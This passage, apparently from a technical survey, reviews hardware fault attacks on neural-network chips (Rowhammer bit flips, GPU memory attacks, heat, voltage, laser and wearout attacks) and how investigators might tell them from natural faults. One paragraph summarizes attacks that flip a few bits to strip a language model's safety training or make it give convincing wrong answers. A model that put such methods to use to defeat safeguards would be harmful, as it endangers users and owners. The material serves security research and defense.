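They also flipped 100 random bits in the same 8-bit ResNet-18, which lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. They didn't report a result for 13 random flips, but 13 would normally do less harm than 100.

If a quantized network collapses and only 13 of its bits differ from the reference copy, accident is a poor explanation. The positions of those bits may be further evidence of an attack. Attacks that search for sensitive weights almost always choose top bits, according to Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. The chance that 13 independent random flips would all hit top bits is 1 in 8^13, or about 1 in 550 billion.

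That figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Memory faults often share a cause, and one broken data line can corrupt the same bit position in many weights. An investigator would have to rule out such a fault before treating the pattern as a sign of intent.

Accidental flips can also be catastrophic, though rarely. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. Each trial flipped about 0.03% of the bits at random, or roughly 200,000 flips. Most trials did little harm, but 26 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, above 100, the chosen threshold for catastrophic failure. Replaying faults from some of the failed trials one at a time revealed single bits that could cause the collapse alone.

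By a rough calculation, if single bits caused all 26 failures, OPT-125M has about 180 such bits among some 680 million, so one accidental flip would hit one with a probability of about 1 in 4 million. An accidental collapse is therefore unlikely on a single device, but an operator with millions of devices should still expect one occasionally. Accidental collapses are more likely in floating-point networks, because one bit in every 32-bit weight is a top exponent bit.

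### Rowhammer

To flip a chosen bit in a real computer, an attacker needs a physical effect on the memory, usually Rowhammer, which even a tenant's program can cause. Ordinary working memory (DRAM) stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory restores every row many times a second. Each access to a row also slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program accesses one row often enough between restorations, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

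An attacker can flip a sensitive weight bit only if it is stored in a weak memory cell, and the locations of these cells are fixed and differ from one memory module to the next. Abumandour and colleagues estimated that if one bit in 100 million can flip, even an attacker who had mapped the weak cells in a whole gigabyte would have only a 0.26% chance of being able to flip one particular bit. For 28 particular bits, the chance is practically zero. Counts like "13 flips" therefore make the 2019 attack look easier than it would be on memory with few weak cells.

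Memory makers have added protections that track busy rows and refresh their neighbors, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them. Bits also flip more easily in denser chips. *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which bits in chips made in 2018–2020 flipped after about a tenth as many accesses as bits in chips from 2012–2013. The paper's own experiments, on 216 DDR4 chips and four HBM2 chips, found a related effect that acts along memory columns and can flip bits in as many as 3,072 rows, so flips far from a busy row are not necessarily natural.

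Some DRAM cells also lose their charge too quickly without any disturbance. Yüksel and colleagues had to separate these natural failures from the flips they caused, so they identified the naturally weak cells and excluded them. This worked in a laboratory where they controlled the temperature and every memory access. An owner investigating a suspicious flip could compare it with a similar map of weak cells, if someone had made one.

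### Flipping bits in graphics cards

Most large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card in *GPUHammer*. On an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, they found eight bit flips across four memory banks after testing each bank for about 30 hours. They found none on two other NVIDIA products, the A100 and RTX 3080. They suggest several possible reasons, including different memory designs and built-in error correction that may have hidden flips in the A100.

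They then used four of the eight flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two of the flips landed on the top exponent bit of a weight, and one such flip was enough to reduce each network's accuracy to almost zero. ResNet-50 fell from 80.3% to 0.08% or less. The other two flips landed in the mantissa and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per network, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the networks' accuracy on average.

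The experiment assumed that the attacker and victim shared one card and that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair a single flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. On the A6000, ECC used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%. For that modest overhead, it would have corrected all eight flips, because each was isolated.

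Error-correcting memory (ECC) no longer fully protects against these attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off, compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer. With so many flips, some memory blocks contained two, which ECC can't repair, or three, which can pass without any error message. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one unrepairable error per hour. Lin and colleagues used such errors to crash the card and, in other tests, to take control of the host computer. Newer GDDR6 cards and cards with other types of memory produced no flips in their tests.

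GPUThor also shows how an attack can make a healthy card look worn out. After an unrepairable error, these cards permanently replace the affected memory row with a spare. Nine such errors in one bank, or 512 on the whole card, raise a flag that qualifies the card for return to the manufacturer as defective. The attack raised this flag on the A6000 within 18 hours. An owner who looked only at the flag would return a healthy card and probably expose its replacement to the same attacker.

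The timing of the errors is more informative than the flag. Lin and colleagues suggest that administrators watch for sudden jumps in repaired errors or retired rows. But they note that undetected triple flips don't cause a row to be retired, and that the counter of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

### An attack that doesn't need the weights

An attacker who has to calculate gradients needs a copy of the weights. CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, does not require one. It exploits the small part of a network that quantization usually leaves at high precision. In image classifiers, this part includes the biases, which the network adds to every output of a channel. A bias often has 32 bits even when the weights have eight, so its upper bits represent far larger values than any weight bit. An error in a bias also affects the whole channel on every input.

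Abumandour and colleagues flipped random single bits in six image classifiers. The average squared change in a network's final scores was 65 to 12,000 times larger for a flip in a typical group of biases than in a typical group of weights. In ResNet-18, a typical flip in the high-precision part noticeably changed 54% of the network's intermediate values and lowered accuracy by 75 points, while a typical flip in the 8-bit weights noticeably changed 1% of those values and did not lower accuracy.

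An attacker can flip nearly any bits in the high-precision part, and so needs to know the network's structure but not the values stored in it. When Abumandour and colleagues simulated up to 32 random flips in that part, each of six image classifiers fell to chance accuracy in at least 89.8% of runs. With up to 64 flips, each of four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters did so in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run took no more than 24 flips for any network. When up to 64 flips were spread over all the bits, the median accuracy of five of the six classifiers was almost unchanged, and the language models were ruined in at most 12.5% of runs. The sixth classifier, which keeps almost a tenth of its bits at high precision, failed in about a third of runs.

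They also carried out the attack with Rowhammer on a desktop computer with current software and protected memory. With a moderate number of prepared memory locations, all four language models fell to 25% in the median run on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing also gives 25%. On average, about 65 flips reached the intended part of each model. ResNet-50, tested here on CIFAR-10, was the most resistant classifier, and its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 21.6%.

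Further training did not remove the weakness. Abumandour and colleagues kept training the six classifiers while flipping up to four bits in each pass through the data. Four fell to chance accuracy in every run, and the average accuracy of the other two fell below 25% after 50 passes. This matters for devices that keep learning in service, because their owners might hope that new training will repair any damage.

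CoarseHammer weakens two of the clues in the previous comparison. First, a precise set of harmful flips used to suggest that the attacker had the weights, which could narrow the list of suspects. An attacker now needs only the network's structure and a program running on the same machine. Second, the flips no longer concentrate in top bits, so an investigator would have to notice instead that they fall in a tiny part of the network. In the four language models, this high-precision part holds less than 0.04% of the bits, so several independent accidents would almost never all land there. But it also occupies relatively few memory pages, so one local memory fault could damage several of its values.

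### Flips that don't simply lower accuracy

Language models can fail in ways that an accuracy test would miss. *TFL* (2026) summarizes an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, in which fewer than 25 flips disabled a model's safety training so that the model produced harmful content. Another, SilentStriker, makes a model give wrong answers in fluent, natural language, so users are less likely to suspect a fault. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* concerns models in which a "router" divides the work among many smaller networks. Flips in the router can make such a model generate text endlessly, which wastes computing time.

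*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a monitor for such attacks, cites a case in which fewer than ten bit flips ruined Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. The owner can at least see that something is wrong after a general collapse like this, but a model that has lost only its safety training may score as well as before on ordinary questions.

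An attacker can sometimes reuse harmful bit flips found in one model against another built on it. Developers often build models that understand images on top of freely available language models. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) selected harmful bits in language models and flipped the same bits in image models built on them. This cut accuracy by at least half in the configurations tested, without a new search. An attacker could therefore study a public model to attack a private product derived from it. Identical flips in several unrelated devices would be strong evidence of a common cause, since cosmic rays would be unlikely to produce them.

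### What carries over to analog chips

None of these experiments used an analog chip, but an analog chip's weights normally begin as a digital file. The chip programs these weights into the crossbar once and then uses them many times, as *Online Soft Error Tolerance in ReRAM Crossbars for Deep Learning Accelerators* (2024) describes. If someone flips a bit in the file before programming, the chip will accurately store the wrong weight.

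Suppose the chip represents each weight by the difference between two cells, as in the first section, with conductances from 16 to 100 µS and a difference of 84 µS representing the code 127. The code 37 from the table is then a difference of 24.5 µS, with the cells at 40.5 and 16 µS. Flipping its top bit changes the code to −91, and the chip programs the cells to 16 and 76.2 µS. Both cells are healthy and match their new targets exactly, so a check against the altered file would find nothing wrong, and reprogramming from that file would restore the error. To detect and correct it, the owner would need a separate reference copy from before the flip.

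A worn-out cell can do almost the same damage. If the chip programs the weight correctly but the second cell later sticks at 100 µS, the difference becomes −59.5 µS, which corresponds to a code of −90. A large jump in one weight is therefore weaker evidence of an attack on an analog chip than on a digital one. Reprogramming the cells can help distinguish wear from an attack, since a stuck cell won't accept a new value but cells that received the wrong target will.

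Some of a network's numbers may never enter the crossbar. Joshi and colleagues, for example, ran batch normalization in software, and VeRA+ stores its drift corrections digitally. Like the biases that CoarseHammer attacks, these numbers are few and affect many outputs. Abumandour and colleagues note that their Rowhammer attack works only on values in DRAM, so a design that keeps these numbers in on-chip memory would escape it, although researchers have used lasers to cause faults in such memory.

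Inside the crossbar, the size of an error depends on how the designers divided the weight among cells. A memory cell can reliably hold only a few distinct levels, so many designs split a weight into slices, as *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) explains. With four levels per cell, for example, a number from 0 to 255 needs four cells. The number 37 would look like this:

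| Cell | Value of one level | Level stored | Number if this cell sticks at its top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 | 0 | 229 |
| Second | 16 | 2 | 53 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 45 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 39 |

The same physical fault changes the number by 192 in the first cell and by 2 in the last. Small weights change most in proportion. If the number was 2, a first cell stuck at its top level makes it 194. *Zero-Space Cost Fault Tolerance for Transformer-based Language Models on ReRAM* (2024) warns that a stuck cell in the most significant position can change a weight by a factor of 10 or even 100. The danger is common because most weights are small. In the first layer of the language model BERT, over 99% of the weights are less than half as large as the biggest one, so their most significant bit is 0. The paper proposes storing extra copies of the most significant bits and setting each bit's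 value by a vote among its copies.

Slicing also affects how much drift an owner can tolerate. If the four levels are evenly spaced between 16 and 100 µS, they are 28 µS apart, so a drift of 3 µS is about a tenth of the gap between levels. Unless the converter rounds it away, this drift shifts the number by about 7 if it occurs in the first cell and by 0.1 if it occurs in the last. A health check with the same tolerance for every cell would be too lax for the first or needlessly strict for the last.

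Other designs store the whole weight in one cell or one pair of cells. No cell then counts for more than another within the weight, and a small disturbance causes only a small error. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (2021) argues that the sum of the errors in a column matters most, because the column's output passes to the next layer. If the sum stays below one step of the converter, the converter can remove it. But in the worst case, a cell sticks at one end of its range. According to *FTT-NAS* (2020), if that cell holds a whole weight, the weight becomes either zero or its largest possible value.

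Storing a weight as the difference between two cells offers some protection against such faults. If one cell sticks, the chip can often adjust the other to restore the difference. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) calculates that a weight is lost only when both cells fail, so if 1% of cells are stuck, only 0.01% of weights are lost. This assumes that cells fail independently. An attacker who knows the layout could damage both cells in a chosen pair, and the figure would then be a poor measure of the network's safety.

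Attackers might also flip values in the crossbar, as in the NeuroHammer simulations, or alter the chip during manufacture so that its bits flip later. *ARMOR-IMC* (2026) considers an insider at a chip factory who thins an insulating layer in magnetic memory cells by less than a nanometer. The current that normally reads a cell can then be strong enough to switch it, so ordinary use flips bits. The owner may blame a poor batch.

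## Attacks with heat, voltage and light

An attacker can cause errors in a chip's calculations without accessing its files, by heating the chip, disturbing its supply voltage or shining a laser into its silicon. Many of these errors disappear when the attack ends, so an owner who tests the chip an hour later may find nothing wrong. Other errors remain in the chip's memory cells. Most of the evidence for analog chips comes from simulations.

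### How heat reaches a neighboring cell

Every cell that carries current produces heat. The power in one cell is the square of the voltage times the conductance, so a whole crossbar produces

P = Σ_j V_j² Σ_i G_ij

In the two-by-two grid from the first section, the upper row (0.2 V across 80 and 30 µS) produces 4.4 microwatts of heat and the lower row produces 0.8. So both the inputs and the weights affect how hot a crossbar gets, and doubling the voltages would quadruple the heat.

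The heat spreads along the metal wires that cells share and through the material between them. Staudigl and colleagues, whose NeuroHammer attack comes up again below, calculate a neighbor's temperature as

T = T0 + α R P

T0 is the temperature of the surroundings, P is the power in the heated cell, and R is that cell's thermal resistance, the number of degrees it warms per watt. The coefficient α is the share of that warming that reaches the neighbor. If the heated cell is 400 K hotter than its surroundings and α is 0.1, the neighbor warms by 40 K. When several cells around the neighbor are heated, their contributions add up.

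The size of α depends on the design. *Thermal Crosstalk Analysis in RRAM Passive Crossbar Arrays* (2023) found that heating between cells becomes prominent when they are closer together. It also varies with a cell's position, because some cells lose heat through the wires faster than others. Al-Mamun and Orlowski (2020), in *Performance Degradation of Nanofilament Switching Due to Joule Heat Dissipation*, also expect worse problems in nanometer-sized arrays, even with extremely short pulses. However, small cells can stay cool in a working array that operates at very low current, such as the one described in *Memristor Crossbars with 4.5 Terabits-per-Inch-Square Density and Two Nanometer Dimension* (2018). In a simulation of that array, the active cell warmed by 1 K and its neighbors by less.

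Warming raises conductance in some cells and lowers it in others. The glass in a PCM cell conducts better when it is warm. In ReRAM cells with a copper filament, resistance rises steeply because the atoms vibrate more and electrons have to jump wider gaps between them, according to *Electron Tunneling between Vibrating Cu Atoms in a Cu Filament*. Both effects can vanish on cooling because neither requires atoms to move to new places.

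### PHANTOM: one tenant heats another

In *PHANTOM*, Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack on a ReRAM chip shared by several customers. Each customer gets its own tiles, and each tile holds 96 crossbars and their converters. The attacker is a customer who cannot read or change the others' weights. It runs a network that draws a lot of power on its own tiles, and the heat spreads to neighboring tiles.

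The simulation describes the effect of heat with one formula:

G_ON(T) = (20 − 0.1(T − 300)) G_OFF

G_ON is a cell's conductance at its highest level, G_OFF is its conductance at its lowest level, and T is the temperature in kelvin. G_OFF stays constant as the temperature rises, but G_ON falls. At 300 K (27 °C), G_ON is 20 times G_OFF. At 350 K it is 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 15 times G_OFF, a drop of 25%, and at 400 K it is 10 times G_OFF, a drop of 50% from its value at 300 K.

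A fall of 25% is enough to confuse neighboring levels. The simulated chip stores each 8-bit weight in four cells with four levels each. If those levels are evenly spaced, they lie at 1, 7.3, 13.7 and 20 times G_OFF. A cell at the top level conducts 15 times G_OFF at 350 K, which is closer to the level below than to its own. In the most significant of the four cells, one level is worth 64 out of 255. (The crossbar doesn't round each cell separately, of course. The missing currents add up in the column.)

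Bommana and colleagues estimated the power of every tile, used a thermal simulator to map the resulting temperatures, and lowered the conductances in each tile to match. They then measured the accuracy of three image classifiers on CIFAR-10. How much heat an attacker could produce depended on what the chip's operator inspected. An attacker who could choose only the inputs to an ordinary network caused no measurable warming, because the network determines what its later layers receive. The strongest attacker controlled both the inputs and the weights of its own network. The researchers consider this attacker realistic where hardware isolation hides each tenant's data even from the operator, so a privacy feature can make the attack easier.

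These are the results for the strongest attacker with 80% of the tiles:

| Victim's network | Tiles on the chip | Warming of the victim | Accuracy before | Accuracy during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8 | 70 | About 15 K | 85.90% | 81.61% |
| ResNet18 | 205 | More than 30 K | 93.14% | 54.57% |
| DenseNet40 | 340 | More than 50 K | 86.92% | 17.76% |

VGG8 lost relatively little accuracy because the simulated chip was small, which left the attacker only 56 tiles to heat it with. For all three networks, the losses became significant once the attacker held at least half of the chip, so a tenant with a small share would achieve little. A victim enclosed by two rings of the attacker's tiles lost considerable accuracy even under a weaker form of the attack. In chips with two stacked layers, the layer farther from the heat sink was affected more, and ResNet18 lost about 3% of its accuracy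 there from ordinary use alone.

### What the fabricated chip showed

Bommana and colleagues only simulated the attack, but they compared their formula with measurements from a real ReRAM chip, a crossbar of 32 by 32 cells. The measurements covered 100 cells programmed to ten levels. As the temperature rose from 300 to 400 K, the high conductance fell from 190 to 150 nanosiemens (nS) and the low one rose from 15 to 20 nS. Their ratio dropped by 40%, from 12.6 to 7.5, which Bommana and colleagues regard as close to the 50% drop given by their formula.

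The match is worse for the conductances themselves. The measured high conductance fell by 21% over this range, less than half the fall in the formula. The gap between high and low conductance, which encodes the weight, shrank by 26%, from 175 to 130 nS, compared with 53% in the formula. The simulated losses may therefore be too large for cells like these. Bommana and colleagues give no accuracy figures based on the measured values, so the size of the error is unknown. The formula's starting ratio of 20 comes from measurements on a different oxide, and other ReRAM cells could respond more strongly or more weakly.

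### The defense, and its limits

Bommana and colleagues propose moving the most important weights out of reach of the heat. For each weight *w* they calculate a sensitivity score,

S = H w²

where H measures how sharply the network's loss curves upward as that weight changes. The chip sets the cells of the highest-scoring 10% of weights in each layer to their lowest conductance, which the heat hardly affects. A digital circuit beside the crossbar stores the missing values and adds their contribution to the column's output. A level of 145, for instance, becomes zero in the crossbar and +145 in the digital circuit.

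In nearly all the simulated cases, the defense restored accuracy to within one or two points of normal and used about 6% more energy. It failed for DenseNet40 when the attacker held 80% of the tiles. It worked reliably for warming of up to 25 K, so Bommana and colleagues suggest that temperature sensors raise an alarm only above that limit. A lower limit would interrupt too many honest customers. They also advise operators to keep shared systems to around 100–150 tiles and not to place one customer's tiles in the middle of another's.

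The defense could worsen the problems described in the previous section, because it gathers the most sensitive tenth of the weights in digital memory, where someone able to flip bits could target them more easily.

### What remains after cooling

The PHANTOM formula uses only the present temperature, not how long the cell was hot, so a cell that returns to 300 K returns to exactly 20 times G_OFF, even after a year at 400 K. Full recovery is an assumption that the paper does not test. The chip measurements don't show whether cells recover either, because Bommana and colleagues report conductance at each temperature but not after the cells cooled again. They call the effect "conductance drift", although drift usually means a change that depends on time and does not reverse when the chip cools.

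Recovery may not be complete. *Thermal Crosstalk Analysis in RRAM Passive Crossbar Arrays* notes that ReRAM cells hold their programmed values less well as they get hotter. An hour of heat should therefore also speed up ordinary aging, by an amount that depends on the energy barrier the atoms must cross. With a barrier of 1 electronvolt, for example, atoms would move about 250 times as fast at 350 K as at 300 K, so one hour at 350 K would cause about as much aging as ten days at 300 K.

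The extra aging caused by a brief heat attack could be too small to detect. In the IBM drift model from the section on aging, the average shift grows with the logarithm of time. Ten extra days of drift would move a month-old cell by an average of only about 0.03 µS, compared with read noise of about 0.8 µS for a cell at 80 µS. A cell programmed the day before would move by about 0.2 µS. This calculation assumes that heat only speeds up the same process, which may not hold at high temperatures. If it does hold, the attack could ruin a network's answers for an hour and afterwards leave the cells almost indistinguishable from their unheated neighbors.

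Stronger heat can cause lasting damage. *Analysis of the Electrical ReRAM Device Degradation Induced by Thermal Cross-Talk* (2023) describes how repeatedly switching one cell heats its neighbors and makes them fail after fewer switching cycles. In extreme cases the heat breaks a neighbor's filament and erases its bit. In related experiments, some broken filaments re-formed on their own within tens of seconds, while others stayed broken. The outcome depended on both the filament's strength and the amount of heat, so the same attack could cause a lasting fault in one cell and a temporary one in another.

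Other types of memory leave different traces. Tisha and Guin (2025), in *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories*, warn that heat can alter the contents of PCM and shorten how long magnetic memory keeps its data. In PCM, the clearest sign of an attack would be crystallization, because a group of cells that had become permanently more conductive would be hard to explain by drift.

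### NeuroHammer: heat that flips a neighbor's bit

Unlike PHANTOM, which warms whole tiles and needs no writes, NeuroHammer targets single cells, and in the simulation its effect remains after the heat is gone. When a simple crossbar programs one cell, it applies the full write voltage across that cell and unavoidably applies about half to the others in the same row and column. Half the voltage is normally harmless because ReRAM cells barely respond to it, but their response speeds up exponentially with temperature. Repeated writes heat the chosen cell, the heat spreads to its neighbors, and a warm neighbor that keeps receiving half the voltage slowly changes state until its bit flips.

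Staudigl and colleagues simulated NeuroHammer in a five-by-five crossbar of cells. Flips took fewer writes when the cells were closer together, each write lasted longer or the surroundings were warmer. The last result means that NeuroHammer and PHANTOM could each make the other more effective, although neither paper combines them. The simulation treated all cells as identical, but in a real array some would flip much sooner than others, and an attacker would first have to find them, as with Rowhammer.

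Physical confirmation was left to future work in 2021, and research since then has mostly extended the simulations. *It's Getting Hot in Here* (Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues, 2025) found the effect in simulated arrays with a transistor at every cell, which gives the chip more control over which cells receive a voltage. Semiconductor Engineering's *NeuroHammer Attacks on ReRAM-Based Memories* summarizes a 2024 study that injected such flips into a simulated computer and used a single one to recover a secret encryption key. *Towards trustworthy neuromorphic computing* (Staudigl, 2025), a dissertation, presents a test platform that can run calculations on real crossbars, but its abstract doesn't claim that the attack worked on it.

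The experiments on broken filaments make NeuroHammer more plausible by showing that heat from a busy cell can destroy a neighbor's data. They don't confirm it, because the heat in those experiments broke filaments, which lowers a cell's conductance. The simulated attack uses the voltage that builds filaments up, so it would raise conductance.

If the attack does work, the flipped bit stays flipped after the array cools, because the cell has changed state. The cell is undamaged and can be rewritten to its old value. An investigator could look for flips that share a row or column with a cell that has been written unusually often, and that cell might itself show wear. The simulations concern cells that store one bit. In an analog cell, the attacker would not have to complete the flip, because the state changes gradually and even a partial change makes the weight wrong. A deliberate change of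 a few microsiemens would look much like relaxation.

### Faults from the supply voltage

Transistors slow down when their supply voltage drops. In the approximation from the section on aging, the delay depends only on the difference between the supply voltage and the threshold voltage. Lowering the supply by 50 millivolts therefore has the same effect as raising the threshold by 50 millivolts, which normally takes about ten years of aging. A brief dip can use up the guardband just as a decade of use can, and the same slow paths through the circuit will fail first. An old chip is easier to disturb than a new one because aging has already used part of its guardband.

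An attacker doesn't always need access to the power supply. Bommana and colleagues review attacks on shared FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers configure themselves. All customers on a chip draw power through the same wiring, so when one draws too much, the voltage drops for the others as well and their circuits make timing errors.

*Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators* (Sapui, 2026) tested voltage faults on an AI accelerator built on an FPGA. The accelerator used hyperdimensional computing instead of a neural network. This method turns each input into a very long vector and picks the class whose stored vector is most similar. Random errors in a few entries hardly affect the comparison, so the method has a reputation for robustness, but carefully targeted voltage faults still caused precise misclassifications. As with bit flips in stored weights, a system's tolerance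 of random errors is a poor guide to how it will cope with an attacker.

In an analog chip, such timing errors would arise in the converters and control logic. The crossbar might be less affected. If a dip lowered every row voltage by 5%, all column currents would also fall by 5%, and in the example from the first section the cat column would still carry more current than the dog column (17.1 µA versus 11.4 µA). A dip that affected only some rows, or that shifted the converter's reference voltage, could change the answer.

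If a voltage dip corrupts a calculation, the next one is correct once the voltage recovers, and the wrong result may be the only trace. A dip while memory is being written can leave a lasting error. In experiments on real magnetic memory, Sapui disturbed the supply voltage while the memory was storing encryption keys, and the wrong bits stayed in the keys. Because the error was the same every time the device used the key, Sapui could work out a complete key from fewer than 20 pairs of encrypted messages.

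A crossbar that checks each cell after programming it would catch many such errors, unless the attacker disturbed the check as well. Sapui lists such checks as a countermeasure for magnetic memory. The bear classifiers of Renaudineau and colleagues would not have had this protection, because they were trained with single pulses and no target value to check against. After a disturbed write, the cell is intact but holds the wrong value, as if the chip had received a wrong target. Too high a voltage can also wear out transistors permanently, which the next section covers.

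### Laser faults

Light that enters silicon frees electrons, which can flow as a brief current where the circuit should carry none. Attackers have long used lasers this way to cause errors in digital chips. In *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing*, Rahman and Burleson (2025) simulated the effect of such a current on a crossbar of 256 by 128 memristors (cells, such as ReRAM, whose resistance depends on past currents).

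In the first part of the study, the memristors kept their resistance and the laser only added to the output current. About 23% of the laser current reached the column's output when it entered at a 5-kilohm cell, and about 7% when it entered at a 20-kilohm cell. (According to the paper's text, cells with higher resistance cause larger shifts, but its table shows the reverse.) An attacker who sees the outputs can use this difference to estimate the stored weights, with an error of 0.3% in the best test case. The extra current stops when the laser is turned off and the weights are unchanged, so the attacker may have copied the network without leaving any trace in the cells.

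The second part used a model in which a strong enough current changes the memristor's state. Weak currents had little effect. The strongest raised the resistance from 138 to 336 ohms, which lowers the conductance by 59%, and the cell kept its new resistance afterwards. It is unclear how the cells of the large crossbar in the first part would have responded to such a current, because they had 15 to 145 times the resistance of this cell. The simulation also doesn't show whether a laser could produce that current in the crossbar, since Rahman and Burleson represented the laser only as an injected current.

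A real laser spot is much wider than a memristor, and Rahman and Burleson consider it impractical to hit a single memristor in a large array, so a successful attack would probably shift a group of adjacent cells at once. Natural relaxation in ReRAM varies from cell to cell, so such a group would stand out, though a local manufacturing defect could look similar. The opened casing would be better evidence, and it would remain even if the attack changed no weights.

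### When a correction preserves the error

A temporary fault can become a lasting one if the chip tries to correct it. Suppose a chip recalibrates while heat from a neighboring tenant is making all its column currents 25% too low. The chip will multiply its outputs by 1.33 to compensate. It keeps doing so after the heat is gone, so its outputs are 33% too high until the next calibration. The cells themselves have not changed, so a direct check of their conductances would show no fault.

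Reprogramming a chip while it is hot is worse, because the error persists after the chip cools. The control circuit sends pulses until the cell conducts its target value, say 80 µS. By the PHANTOM formula, a cell at the top of its range that conducts 80 µS at 350 K will conduct about 107 µS at 300 K. The programming log would record a success, and the wrong weight would remain until someone reprogrammed the cell at a normal temperature. A method like VeRA+, which relies only on the time since programming, avoids this problem but also does nothing about the heat's effects while the chip is hot.

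An owner can guard against both mistakes by recording the temperature at every calibration and write. A log of the correction factors would also help, because a factor that jumps and then returns to its old value doesn't fit ordinary drift. A heat attack could cause this, but so could a blocked fan or a hot afternoon.

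## Attacks that speed up wear

Wear is the hardest damage to attribute, because an attacker can cause it through the same physical processes that age every chip. A deliberately aged transistor has the same trapped charge as one that aged in ordinary use, and a worn-out memory cell is stuck in the same way whatever the cause. An investigator therefore has to examine how fast the part wore, whether the worst wear is where ordinary use would likely cause it, and what the chip was doing while the part wore.

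The main studies of deliberate transistor aging simulated digital circuits, and none aged a physical chip. They matter for analog chips because the logic around a crossbar uses the same kinds of transistors.

### Why a little extra stress costs so much life

A signal in a digital circuit has to cross a chain of logic gates, called a path, within one clock cycle. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* uses a standard model of how NBTI, the aging of PMOS transistors, slows such a path. The delay added after time t is

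Δd(t) = C tⁿ S, where S = Σ_i (β_i / (1 − β_i))ⁿ

β_i is the fraction of the time that the PMOS transistor in gate *i* is switched on, and therefore under stress. S adds up the stress over all the gates in the path. C depends on the temperature and the manufacturing process, and the exponent n is about 1/6. A gate under stress half the time adds 1 to S, and a gate under stress 90% of the time adds 1.44. (The formula breaks down for a transistor that never rests, because its term becomes infinite.)

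The path starts to fail when the added delay uses up the guardband, G. Setting Δd equal to G and solving for t gives the lifetime:

lifetime = (G / (C S))^(1/n) ≈ (G / (C S))⁶

The path's lifetime therefore varies as the inverse sixth power of S. If S grows by 39%, the path lasts about a seventh as long, because 1.39⁶ is about 7.2. If every gate in the path is normally under stress half the time, an attacker can cause this increase without extreme conditions by raising that share to 88%.

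The same exponent makes the attack hard to notice. Suppose a path has a guardband of 10% and normal use consumes it in five years. The formula then gives these delays:

| Time in service | Added delay in normal use | Added delay with S 39% larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| 8.5 months | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| 2 years | 8.6% | 11.9% |
| 5 years | 10.0% | 13.9% |

The attacked path fails after eight and a half months, but by then a normal path has already slowed by 7.2%. A 10% added delay could come from five years of normal use or less than nine months of attack, so an investigator who doesn't know the chip's age and workload can infer little from the delay.

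### Wearing out a processor with a program

The stress on a transistor depends on the values that pass through the circuit, so a program can influence how the circuit ages. In *MAGIC*, Karimi, Kanuparthi and colleagues (2015) simulated this on the OpenSPARC T1, a processor whose design is public. They wrote a program that keeps the slowest path in the processor's execution stage under stress. After a month of continuous running at 80 °C, the path was 10.92% slower, more than the 10% guardband they assumed. It was 13.25% slower after two months and 16.8% after six. At 100 °C, the first month alone slowed it by 12.9%.

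For comparison, they ran randomly chosen instructions, which slowed the path by only 0.28% in a month and 0.41% in six months. This comparison probably overstates how much faster the attack ages a processor than normal programs do. If the slowdown grows as the sixth root of time, 0.41% after six months becomes about 0.6% after five years. Designers probably wouldn't need a 10% guardband if normal programs aged a processor so little.

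MAGIC also requires complete control of the operating system, because an ordinary system would interrupt the stress by switching between tasks. Karimi and colleagues admit that a program running nonstop for weeks would be very easy to spot in the record of processor use, but in their scenarios the attacker controls that record. In one, an owner wears out a scratched phone to get a free replacement under warranty. In another, a manufacturer ages its old models to sell new ones, and in a third, a supplier sabotages military equipment it has sold abroad. The manufacturer and the supplier would want the damage to pass for normal aging. A usage log would help an investigator only if someone other than the suspect had kept it.

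*Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* describes an attack that needs less access. The attacker has an ordinary user account and detailed knowledge of the circuit, and aims to cause a few wrong results rather than disable the processor. The researchers simulated the floating-point unit of an open-source RISC-V processor separately from the rest of the chip. The strongest of their six attack programs aged one path of 25 gates 7.1 times as fast as ordinary benchmark programs did on average. If the guardband would normally last five years, the path could fail in about eight months. The weakest program aged the path only a little faster than the benchmarks did. In a separate calculation, which used models of gates aged for two years at 85 °C, the strongest program slowed the path by 13.0%, which exceeds the assumed guardband of 10%.

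A signal that arrives too late leaves the previous value in place. In one simulated calculation, a single late bit changed the exponent and made the result too large by a factor of tens of millions. The error appears only when the correct value differs from the previous one. A health check that repeats the same calculation could therefore miss the fault, because the slow signal has settled by the second attempt.

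Where the damage occurs can help an investigator tell an attack from natural aging. When the researchers simulated a more evenly aged unit, it got the sign and half the digits of the result wrong. The targeted attack corrupted far fewer bits. Errors confined to a few bits in an otherwise healthy unit therefore fit an attack better than general wear, although natural aging also affects some paths before others.

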